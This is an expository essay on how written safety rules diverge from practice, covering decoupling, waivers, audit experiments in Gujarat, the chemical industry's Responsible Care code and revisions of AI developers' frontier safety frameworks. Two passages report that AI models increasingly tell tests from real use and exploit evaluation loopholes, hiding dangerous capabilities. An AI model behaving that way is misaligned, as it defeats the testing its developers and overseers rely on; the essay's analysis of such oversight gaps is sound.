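# Written safety rules and actual practice under voluntary frameworks

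## What it means for a written rule to govern conduct

A voluntary code is a set of rules that a company or industry writes for itself and that no outside body compels it to follow. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have used such codes to prevent accidents, and since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI systems have published their own. A code governs conduct only to the extent that people act differently because it exists.

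A written rule is what a text requires, of whom and when. The rule in use is the one that people in an organisation follow and expect one another to follow, even if nobody wrote it down. For example, a workshop may have had a No Smoking sign by its door for years, while the staff smoke at their benches and the foreman joins them. The written rule forbids smoking, but the rule in use allows it. New staff learn this within a morning, and one who went outside to smoke would get puzzled looks.

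Whether a written rule governs conduct depends as much on what people expect to happen if they are seen breaking it as on how they behave. Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, studied a Dutch coke factory with a permanent staff of about 270. He accompanied its shifts for a month in 1995 and returned in 1998 to collect 104 questionnaires and 69 interviews. Employees followed most of the safety rules without hesitation but regularly broke some. One repairman said he had brought fire hoses and two extinguishers to a job on the gas pipes and taken them along to the next oven. He then found that he still had two bolts to grind at the previous oven, and went back without the equipment because dragging it there was too much trouble. He said he did such things secretly. A man who hides a breach expects trouble if somebody notices, so the written rule was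 probably still in use at that factory, unlike in the workshop, where nobody hides the ashtray.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, made the same distinction between rules in form and rules in use. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she counted as working rules only those that people use, monitor and enforce when choosing what to do. Enforcement means detecting departures from a rule and imposing a consequence, which can be informal. If the staff tease the one colleague who obeys the sign, they are enforcing their custom more than anyone enforces the sign.

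### Voluntary codes and frontier safety frameworks

Several companies may share a voluntary code, often through a trade association that can at least embarrass a member that breaks it. An internal framework is one that a single company writes for its own staff. That company can amend the framework, decides what its words mean and judges its own compliance unless it invites an outsider to do so. This control matters mainly when following a rule would make the company lose money, time or position, because most rules are easy to follow most of the time.

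A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. In a scientific assessment that began with the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They noted that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

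A framework of this kind has to specify four things. The first is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One possible threshold is the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The second is a test of whether a model has reached that level. The third is the safeguard the developer must then put in place, such as access limits, tighter security or monitoring of user requests. The fourth is who has the authority to interpret ambiguous results and delay a release if the safeguard is not ready. The developer then usually publishes the test results and safeguards in a system card, a report released with the model, which some companies call a model card.

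In practice, the decision is seldom as clear-cut as the written scheme. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. All three reported stronger protections as a precaution, including enhanced security and real-time monitoring. This is some evidence that testing affected conduct, though it rests on the developers' own accounts. The report also describes the frameworks as setting out measures that developers *intend* to implement.

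### Why an organisation keeps a rule it does not follow

Lawyers noticed the gap between text and practice long before sociologists named it. Roscoe Pound, an American jurist and later dean of Harvard Law School, published "Law in Books and Law in Action" in 1910. Decoux translates and introduces the article in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique*. It opens with a scene from Mark Twain in which Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn want to free Jim by tunnelling under the cabin that holds him. Tom has read that prisoners dig with knives, so the boys do the same until about midnight, when their hands are blistered. Tom then throws his knife away and asks Huck for a knife. Huck offers his own, but Tom throws that away too and asks again. Huck finally understands and passes him a pickaxe, and Tom goes back to work without a word.

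Pound thought that legal officials had often departed from the rules while claiming to follow them, like Tom Sawyer digging with a pickaxe and calling it a knife. He put much of the blame on the written law and on those who revered it. In his view, statutes were too rigid, legal thinking had cut itself off from social change, and the justice system was slow and expensive. Decoux points out that Pound opposed the growing freedom of judges and juries, but accepted that a court's departure from the written law could be welcome when it repaired a manifest injustice. So a gap between rule and practice does not by itself show that the people who depart from the rule are at fault, because the rule may be a bad one.

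In the late 1940s, Alvin Gouldner and a research team studied a plant that mined gypsum and made wallboard from it, and he published *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* about it in 1954. *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, sorts the plant's rules by who accepted them. In what Gouldner called representative bureaucracy, managers and workers both believed in the rules and expected compliance. In punishment-centred bureaucracy, one side forced a rule on the other. Mock bureaucracy, the category that fits the workshop's sign, covered rules that neither side accepted or followed, usually because somebody higher up had imposed them and they meant nothing inside the plant.

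Gouldner's plant also changed managers. The first, a lenient man Gouldner called "Old Doug", had forgiven various transgressions; his successor, under pressure to raise production, forgave very little. The rules in use can evidently change with one appointment while the written rules stay the same. Mock bureaucracy can also be deadly. Hynes and Prasad (1997), in *Patterns of ‘Mock Bureaucracy’ in Mining Disasters*, applied the idea to the explosion at the Westray coal mine in Canada and argued that many mining disasters probably grow out of workplaces where people violate safety rules overtly. The coke factory was different because the repairman there broke the rule in secret.

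*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the best-known explanation of why an owner would keep a sign that is not enforced. They argue that to survive, an organisation must work efficiently and also be seen as proper by investors, courts, officials and the public. A firm without a safety department or a personnel office looks negligent, whatever happens on its shop floor. They use No Smoking signs as one example. A company needs the signs "regardless of their enforcement", because without them it risks charges of negligence and, in the extreme case, the closure of its building.

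Rules that an organisation adopts for outside approval tend to fit the work badly. They are general while the work is particular, they take time, and they may contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan find a drawback in each obvious response. An organisation that refuses the rules loses support. One that follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from outsiders soon disappoints the people who depend on it. If it admits that the rules do not fit the work, it destroys the credibility they were meant to provide, and if it promises reform, it concedes that its present structure is not legitimate. The stable solution is decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy on display while daily work follows other rules. Managers hand tasks to professionals and do not look closely, goals stay vague, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Outside bodies such as boards, accrediting agencies and government offices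 often accept credentials at face value, since inspection might reveal something nobody wants to find.

Meyer and Rowan expect rules and work to stay close together where buyers can easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, for example, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. Safety looks more like schooling, because its product is accidents that do not happen. The article is theoretical. It offers six propositions with illustrations and ends with hypotheses for others to test, so it explains how decoupling could arise but not how common it is. Meyer and Rowan do not treat decoupling as fraud. They say that people who believe in the formal policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right.

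### Five ways in which text and practice part

Decoupling is a settled state, and organisations can reach it, or something like it, in different ways. In the simplest case, people ignore a rule that remains in the text, and nobody records a decision to set it aside. This can happen gradually, as each departure that ends without harm makes the next one look acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

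A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed even though a rule's condition is not met. For example, an owner who has banned smoking might sign a note that lets the night shift smoke until new ventilation arrives. The note has a name and date on it, and a later reader can ask whether the reasons were good. They may well have been, since no one who writes a rule foresees every case. But if the owner signs every request, the rule in practice only requires workers to get a signature before they smoke.

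People can also change what a rule means while keeping its words. For example, they may stop counting a loading bay as "indoors" when its door is open. Safety frameworks leave a lot of room for this because so much in them depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a threshold applies once tests *show* that a model could help a novice build a weapon. If the tests are inconclusive, a reader who takes the rule literally will release the model without the extra safeguards, while a reader who takes it to apply whenever tests *cannot exclude* that possibility will add them.

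An owner can also close the gap between rule and practice by rewriting the rule to match the practice, whether that means weakening or strengthening it. Suppose the owner replaces the sign with one that bans smoking only near the solvents. That may be a sensible correction of the kind Pound wanted. But anyone who compares current conduct with the current text will find perfect compliance, so judging whether the rule governed conduct also requires the earlier version and the owner's explanation of the change. A silent revision is a material change to a framework's commitments that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision.

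Finally, an organisation can follow only the letter of a rule. For example, everybody in the workshop steps just outside the door to smoke, and the smoke drifts back in. The staff know that this defeats the rule's purpose. In "From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk" (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a related but more troubling case, in which an organisation carries out a policy in earnest and the policy still fails to serve its purpose. They called this means-ends decoupling and distinguished it from not carrying out a policy. They expected it to become more common as outsiders demand more audits and transparency, because an organisation under scrutiny finds it easier to carry out a policy of doubtful use than to leave one undone.

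AI testing can fail in this way. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer might run every test its framework prescribes, publish the results honestly, and still miss a capability that crosses the framework's threshold, and an auditor who checked only whether the tests took place would find nothing wrong.

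### When practice is stricter than the text

Unwritten rules do not always undermine written ones, as the political scientists Gretchen Helmke and Steven Levitsky argued in "Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics" (2004). They define an informal institution as a shared and usually unwritten rule that people create, pass on and enforce outside official channels. A habit does not qualify, because nobody gets into trouble for breaking one. They distinguish four kinds of informal institution, based on whether the official rule is effective and whether the unwritten rule leads to a similar result.

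| | The written rule is effective | The written rule is ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **The unwritten rule leads to a similar result** | Complementary: staff obey the sign, and by custom they also leave their lighters in their lockers | Substitutive: the owner never enforces the sign, but the crew itself stops anyone from smoking near the solvents |
| **The unwritten rule leads to a different result** | Accommodating: nobody smokes inside, and custom lets everyone smoke in the doorway | Competing: custom allows smoking at the benches, and whoever obeys the sign breaks the custom |

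Most worries about voluntary codes are about the bottom row. In the top row, practice is stricter than the text or achieves the text's purpose without relying on it. A no-smoking sign might cover only the paint store, while the crew, who remember a fire, let nobody smoke anywhere on the site. An AI developer might likewise hold back a model that its framework would have allowed it to release. An observer who looked only for breaches would miss such cases and underrate the organisation.

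People can drop a stricter custom without notice, though, because they never promised anyone they would keep it. The crew could start smoking in the yard next week without taking down a sign or asking for a waiver, and an outsider who knew only the written rule would have no reason to think anything had changed.

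## How to tell whether the rule or the practice is in force

By joining the coke workers' shifts for a month, Mascini learned which rules they followed. Outsiders rarely get that chance at a chemical company or an AI developer, so they usually have to infer the rule in use from what the organisation did on particular occasions, its records, and other people's measurements. Each kind of evidence can mislead on its own.

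### What the organisation does when the rule is costly

Most compliance is weak evidence that a rule is in force. If nobody on the night shift smokes, clean air in the workshop is no evidence that anyone heeds the no-smoking sign. An AI developer that releases a model far below every capability threshold has complied with its framework, but it would have released the model the same way without one. Better evidence comes from cases in which the organisation would lose money, time or position by following the rule. For example, a developer might discover a week before a launch that its safeguards are not ready, while a competitor is about to release a similar model.

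Bayes' rule shows how much such a case should change an observer's mind. She multiplies her starting odds that the rule governs conduct by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what she saw if the rule governs, divided by its probability if the rule does not. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They assume that she starts at even odds, and that an organisation complies in a costly case with probability 0.9 if the rule governs and 0.2 if it does not. The 0.2 is above zero because an organisation can have other reasons to comply, such as fear of a lawsuit.

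| What the observer sees | Probability if the rule governs | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that the rule governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in an easy case | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| Compliance in a costly case | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | about 82% |
| Departure in a costly case | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | about 11% |

One instance of compliance in a hard case turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82% (4.5 divided by 5.5). A hundred easy cases would leave her at 50%, because each multiplies the odds by 1. With these figures, a departure shifts the odds more than an instance of compliance in a hard case does. If she saw one of each, and the two cases were independent, she would end at 36%.

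The answer depends on the observer's initial estimate and on how well she has guessed the probabilities. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 53% after one instance of costly compliance. The 0.2 probability that an organisation indifferent to the rule would comply anyway is particularly hard to judge. If reporters and regulators are watching, that probability might be 0.7, and the same conduct would then raise an initial estimate of 50% only to about 56%. Compliance is therefore stronger evidence when the organisation had little reason to think that anyone would find out.

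Outsiders can also misjudge how much a company gave up to follow its safety rules. A company that delays a product and cites those rules may have had a product that did not work yet. Organisations also tend to publicise the times they gave something up for safety and keep quiet about the others, so the publicly known cases are not a representative sample.

### How people react to a departure

An observer learns more from a departure if she also knows how others responded to it. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Habits and rules both involve regular behaviour. Friends may have a habit of going to the cinema every Saturday, but one who stays at home has done nothing wrong. If the men of a community take off their hats in church and others reproach a man who keeps his on, the community has a rule. Hart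 added that people generally regard the reproach as justified, including most of those who receive it, and that at least some members must see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group.

Hart held that a group can have a rule even though a minority breaks it and refuses to accept it as a standard, so a single breach does not show that the rule is no longer in force. After a breach, an observer can ask whether a colleague objected, whether managers supported the objector, and whether the person responsible offered an excuse. Excuses matter because people seldom make them for conduct they think is acceptable. The observer can also look for criticism of people who follow the rule, as when staff tease the one colleague who obeys the No Smoking sign.

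Criticism alone does not prove that there is a rule, though. Kaplan's *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2021) discusses a well-known objection by G. J. Warnock, which later writers moved from cricket to baseball. Batters leave the plate after three strikes, and fielders move closer when a weak batter comes up. Spectators criticize players who fail to do either, but a batter who stays has broken a rule, while a fielder who stays back seems only to have played badly. Kaplan defends Hart and finds merit in an earlier reply by Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, who held that there is a rule for the fielders too, an unspoken one outside the official rules.

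A director who is furious about an early product release may be angry that staff broke a safety rule or that they embarrassed the company in front of customers. The reasons she gives help to show which, especially if she cites the rule before anything has gone wrong. A reprimand that follows a newspaper story may be a punishment for getting caught. Most of this criticism takes place in meetings and private messages, so outsiders learn of it mainly through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries. If they have heard of no objection, that may only be because they haven't seen the company's records.

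### The order of events

If a framework requires a developer to test a model before release, an observer can compare the date of the test results with the date of the release. These dates are easier to obtain than private messages. A test that finished after a decision cannot have informed it. The observer can also check how much time passed between the results and the release, since a committee that received a long safety report an hour before launch could not have reviewed it properly.

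If a company launches a product before running the required safety test, that is strong evidence that the rule is not in force. Running the test first proves less, because managers can decide in spring to launch, run the test in summer and ignore its result. A schedule that leaves enough time to act on a bad result is better evidence that the rule is in force, and a bad result that changed the schedule is better still. It can also be hard to say when the decision was made, because the company may have promised the product to customers and booked the advertising before anyone signs the approval.

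The same comparison works for changes to the rule. If a company weakens a rule shortly before it would have stopped a product, the company may have changed the rule to suit the product. The change may also be innocent, because people often read a rule closely for the first time when it is about to bind them, and then find real mistakes in it. An observer can ask whether the company's reasons would have been just as good a year earlier, and whether it announced the change before it knew the test result.

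### The record of waivers

A waiver is evidence that a condition was not met and that somebody thought this required permission. The request counts in the organisation's favour, because people don't apply for exceptions to a rule that everyone ignores. It also helps to know how many requests the approver refused, whether the reasons fit the particular case, and whether the same problem returns. A long run of approvals for one problem suggests that the exception has become normal practice. For example, NASA managers repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the space shuttle's booster seals before the Challenger accident of 1986.

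Even the refusal rate may not distinguish a strict manager from a lax one. If staff know that a strict manager will turn down weak requests, they submit only strong ones, and she approves nearly all of them, as a lax manager would. An absence of waiver requests is even harder to interpret, because it occurs both when an organisation always meets the condition and when people depart from the rule without asking. To tell these apart, an observer needs a count of unmet conditions that does not come from the people who would have had to report them.

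### Reported results against measured results

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a count for industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The pollution limits were law, not a voluntary code, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the markets for credit ratings and for certification under international environmental standards.

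On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But auditors, officials and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

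The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, and it ran for two years from 2009. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left 240 under the existing system. They changed four things for the treatment plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money, which they had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. The auditor's income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.
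- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew that such back-checks could happen but not where.
- In the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

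Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers did not pass these results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. They could therefore compare what auditors reported under that system with what the colleges found at the same plants shortly afterwards.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust from boilers, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. False reports of compliance were about 80% less common in the treatment group. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more violations at the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

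The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups, including plants that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the treatment group. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, expresses the fall as 28%. Most of the fall came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This matches the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they gave reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

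The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Two of them, accuracy pay and back-checks, may have had effects of their own. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when accuracy pay began, and at plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their other clients had recently been back-checked. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment, using software to choose the auditor so that officials could not.

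The experiment is a reason to be wary of certificates of compliance with a voluntary code that a company buys for itself. It is weaker evidence that honest audits alone would change conduct. The Gujarat plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had water or electricity cut off at about one in ten of them in the year before the study. Independent measurement would have less effect where nobody acts on the result.

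Back-checks can also miss problems that the original tests missed. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants by the same methods as the auditors, so they could catch a false reading but not a harmful substance that neither group had tested for. Repeating an AI developer's safety tests would likewise help little if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

### Results crowded just inside a limit

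Reported figures alone can sometimes raise suspicion. At plants under the old system, auditors put 73% of the dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Real emissions vary for many reasons, so it would be odd for so many of a region's plants to pass so narrowly. An auditor inventing a reading might well choose that range, because it shows compliance without attracting attention.

But Duflo and colleagues considered two other ways the pattern could have arisen. Plants might have cleaned their emissions just enough to pass, to save money, in which case the crowding would be evidence that the rule did govern their conduct, if only barely. Or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could already narrowly meet. The back-checks ruled out both explanations, since only 19% of the independent dust readings fell just below the limit. Many were far above it. Others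 were far below it, so auditors had made some clean plants look dirtier than they were, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a routine figure than to measure and document a very low one.

Crowding just under a threshold is a reason to measure independently, but it is not conclusive on its own. It is visible only across many results, such as those from a region with hundreds of plants. An AI developer that releases a few major models a year produces too few results to show a pattern, and a single score just under a capability threshold could easily be chance. In that case, it is more useful to ask whether the developer changed the test or repeated it until the score fell below the threshold.

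### Members against non-members

Where many companies could join a voluntary code but only some do, researchers can compare members with non-members, as they have done with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. If members have fewer accidents than similar non-members, the code may be the reason.

The main problem is selection, since companies choose whether to join. If members have half as many accidents as non-members, they may have been safer before they joined, and may have signed up because the code required nothing they were not already doing. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, if companies with bad records join to improve their reputation. A researcher can reduce these biases by checking whether members improved faster than non-members after joining. Even then, a company might join just when a new chief executive has decided to spend more on safety,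 and the researcher would wrongly attribute the resulting improvement to the code.

The Gujarat researchers avoided this problem by deciding themselves which plants entered the treatment group. They also measured pollution at plants that had submitted no audit, since those might have been the worst polluters. No one assigns AI safety frameworks at random, and by 2026 every major developer of frontier models had published one, which left few comparable companies without a framework. Researchers therefore have to compare companies with stronger and weaker texts, or the same company before and after a change.

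### Changes in the text

Since a company can rewrite a rule to match its practice, an observer also needs the earlier versions of the text. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions, then compared successive versions line by line.

Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a developer bound itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". He tracked 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, its strength, who had to act, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a test result. He did not count rewording that kept the same force.

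He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each material change. Some changes were announced. Meta's list of changes, for instance, stated that the measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Others were partly announced, meaning the account mentioned the commitment or its general type without giving the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve, but its list of changes mentioned only an adjustment to the schedule. A change was silent if the account did not identify even the type of commitment.

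Zhu calculated two rates, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

*Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes*

*Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company, and these contained 392 material changes. Of those, 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 30%. The strict rate also counts partly announced changes and was 64% (252 of 392). The pooled figures leave out the best and the worst practice. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, which Zhu treated as having no silent changes. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so there was nothing to compare with the text.

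Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes that Zhu traced from an earlier text (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. For example, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and xAI dropped a 50% limit on how often a model could be dishonest in one test. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. A count also gives every change the same weight, although adding a strong promise can matter more than loosening several minor ones.

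On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since an organisation that wants outside approval would be quicker to describe what it has added than what it has loosened, though he does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but with weakenings they more often mentioned the subject and left the direction of the change unclear.

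These percentages may not be exact. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the texts independently. The other coders were language models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's framework was among the documents. They agreed well on whether a change was material but much less on whether the company had announced it. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu also had no comparison group, so his study can't show whether AI developers disclose their changes worse than, say, banks do when they revise their policies.

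Tracking changes to the text cannot show whether anyone followed either version. A company may delete a promise it never kept, or delete one and keep doing what it required. But the other tests depend on the older text, which a developer can replace without changing the version number. Zhu found nine files replaced this way. Most of the replacements only corrected typography, links or other small details. In one, however, Meta narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them, and both texts were labelled version 1.1.

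## Safety codes in chemicals and nuclear power

Two American industries wrote safety rules for themselves after accidents that turned the public against them. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and nuclear utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 the US chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care. Each industry feared that another accident at one company would damage all the others. INPO sent inspectors to the plants, but the chemical companies mostly graded their own compliance.

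### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Responsible Care began in Canada, where Dow had surveyed opinion around its plants in the early 1980s. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report in *Responsible Care* (2004) that people living within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by their opinion of the whole industry. The Canadian producers' association had already written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but several members balked at signing it because their lawyers worried that a judge might use it after an accident to decide whether the company had taken proper care. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal disaster, the association made signing a condition of membership.

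In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted its own version of the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required every member to take part. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members committed to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale.

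The codes specified what activities companies should carry out but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with the chief executive's signature, but nobody outside the company had to check it. At first there was no deadline, and only the consultant who added up the figures knew how any one company was doing, as Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002). In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving one of its committees the names of companies that were behind. Board members and staff then urged those companies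 to do more.

The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code. It had expelled none by the time Nash wrote, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. Trade associations also depend on their members' dues, so they lose income when they expel a company.

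Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, expected the different interests of large and small companies to strain this kind of scheme. A well-known multinational can lose a lot from another company's accident, while a small, little-known company can spend nothing and still benefit if the industry's image improves. He recommended adding government and other outside oversight.

### Whether members cut their toxic releases

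King and Lenox tested two opposite predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies because they could shame poor performers, adopt shared values and teach one another better methods. Or some companies might join to look respectable and then make less effort once the pressure on them eased.

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report how much of certain chemicals they release. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

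Pounds of chemical are a poor measure of harm, because the inventory included both food colouring and phosgene, which armies have used as a weapon. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by the size of accidental spill that a company had to report to the government:

*Weighted releases = the sum, over all chemicals, of (pounds released ÷ reportable spill in pounds)*

The reportable spill was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in the same line of business and the same year, would normally release, and scored each plant by the difference:

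*Relative emissions = actual weighted releases − expected weighted releases*

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox put these scores on a common scale and averaged them across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight. They counted a year-to-year fall in a company's score as an improvement.

The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry, and they worked in dirtier branches. They were also larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. These findings fit both predictions, since well-known companies have reputations to protect and dirty companies have more criticism to deflect.

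After joining Responsible Care, companies improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small but unlikely to be due to chance, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where improvement had a standard deviation of about 0.4. To allow for self-selection, King and Lenox also compared each company only with itself over time. The estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This second estimate relied only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, a small part of the sample. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, though they were more confident that it had not sped it up.

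Weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members stayed roughly the same. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have affected non-members more than members, by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

Their models explained only about 5% to 7% of the variation in relative improvement, partly because a factory's releases tend to stay flat for years and then drop when it installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

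### Why pollution and accidents could move in opposite directions

Economists who later studied 3,278 chemical plants, using data from 1988 to 2001, tried harder to correct for self-selection. They predicted whether a company would be a member from facts that should not themselves affect pollution at a given plant, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, equivalent to losing about four years of progress, since pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. The estimate would be unreliable if those facts were related to the plant's own pollution, for example if a company with several dirty plants ran all of its plants badly.

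The same economists found that membership made industrial accidents less likely. Both findings can be true, because managers have different reasons to care about accidents and pollution. An explosion stops production, may kill the company's own workers and puts the whole industry in the news. Routine releases are often legal and end up as a line in a government database. Even a company that cared only about profit could gain from a meeting where engineers explained how to prevent explosions. The pollution code called for spending that might bring the company much less in return, and it let the company choose the amount.

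King and Lenox had made the related argument that the industry was protecting its shared reputation rather than the air and water. A plant that avoids explosions while releasing somewhat more solvent does little harm to that reputation. Some companies may therefore have followed the process safety code but not the pollution code.

Members also seem to have taken the distribution code seriously. Nash describes research from 1995 at 16 mid-sized companies. All of them had set up audits of the carriers that moved their chemicals, even those that said Responsible Care had changed little beyond their paperwork. Several had trained their distributors, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short.

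### Outside auditors and expulsions

This pressure led the distributors to write a code with much stronger enforcement. Different chemical manufacturers were auditing the same distributor, each using its own procedure, and the distributors wanted a single procedure that would satisfy everyone. Their association adopted the code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing to have an outside auditor check their environmental policies. After voting in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more that refused them.

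The distributors' association was also a group of competitors that depended on dues, yet it expelled some companies, so those obstacles to enforcement could be overcome. Its members, however, had customers who wanted proof of compliance and could take their business elsewhere. The association expelled the companies for refusing an audit, not for unsafe practice, and it kept their names secret.

The manufacturers moved more slowly. From 1994 the American manufacturers' association offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had a written plan for a transport accident, for example, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. By July 2000 about half of the members had gone through a review.

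All but the newest members of the Canadian association had completed or begun an outside verification by the time Moffet and colleagues wrote. The association had also asked one company to leave for neglecting the public outreach requirements. Members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues do not attribute the whole cut to Responsible Care, because legal limits and government programmes also encouraged reductions. But both members and outsiders told them that Responsible Care had helped to spread the cuts beyond a few leading companies.

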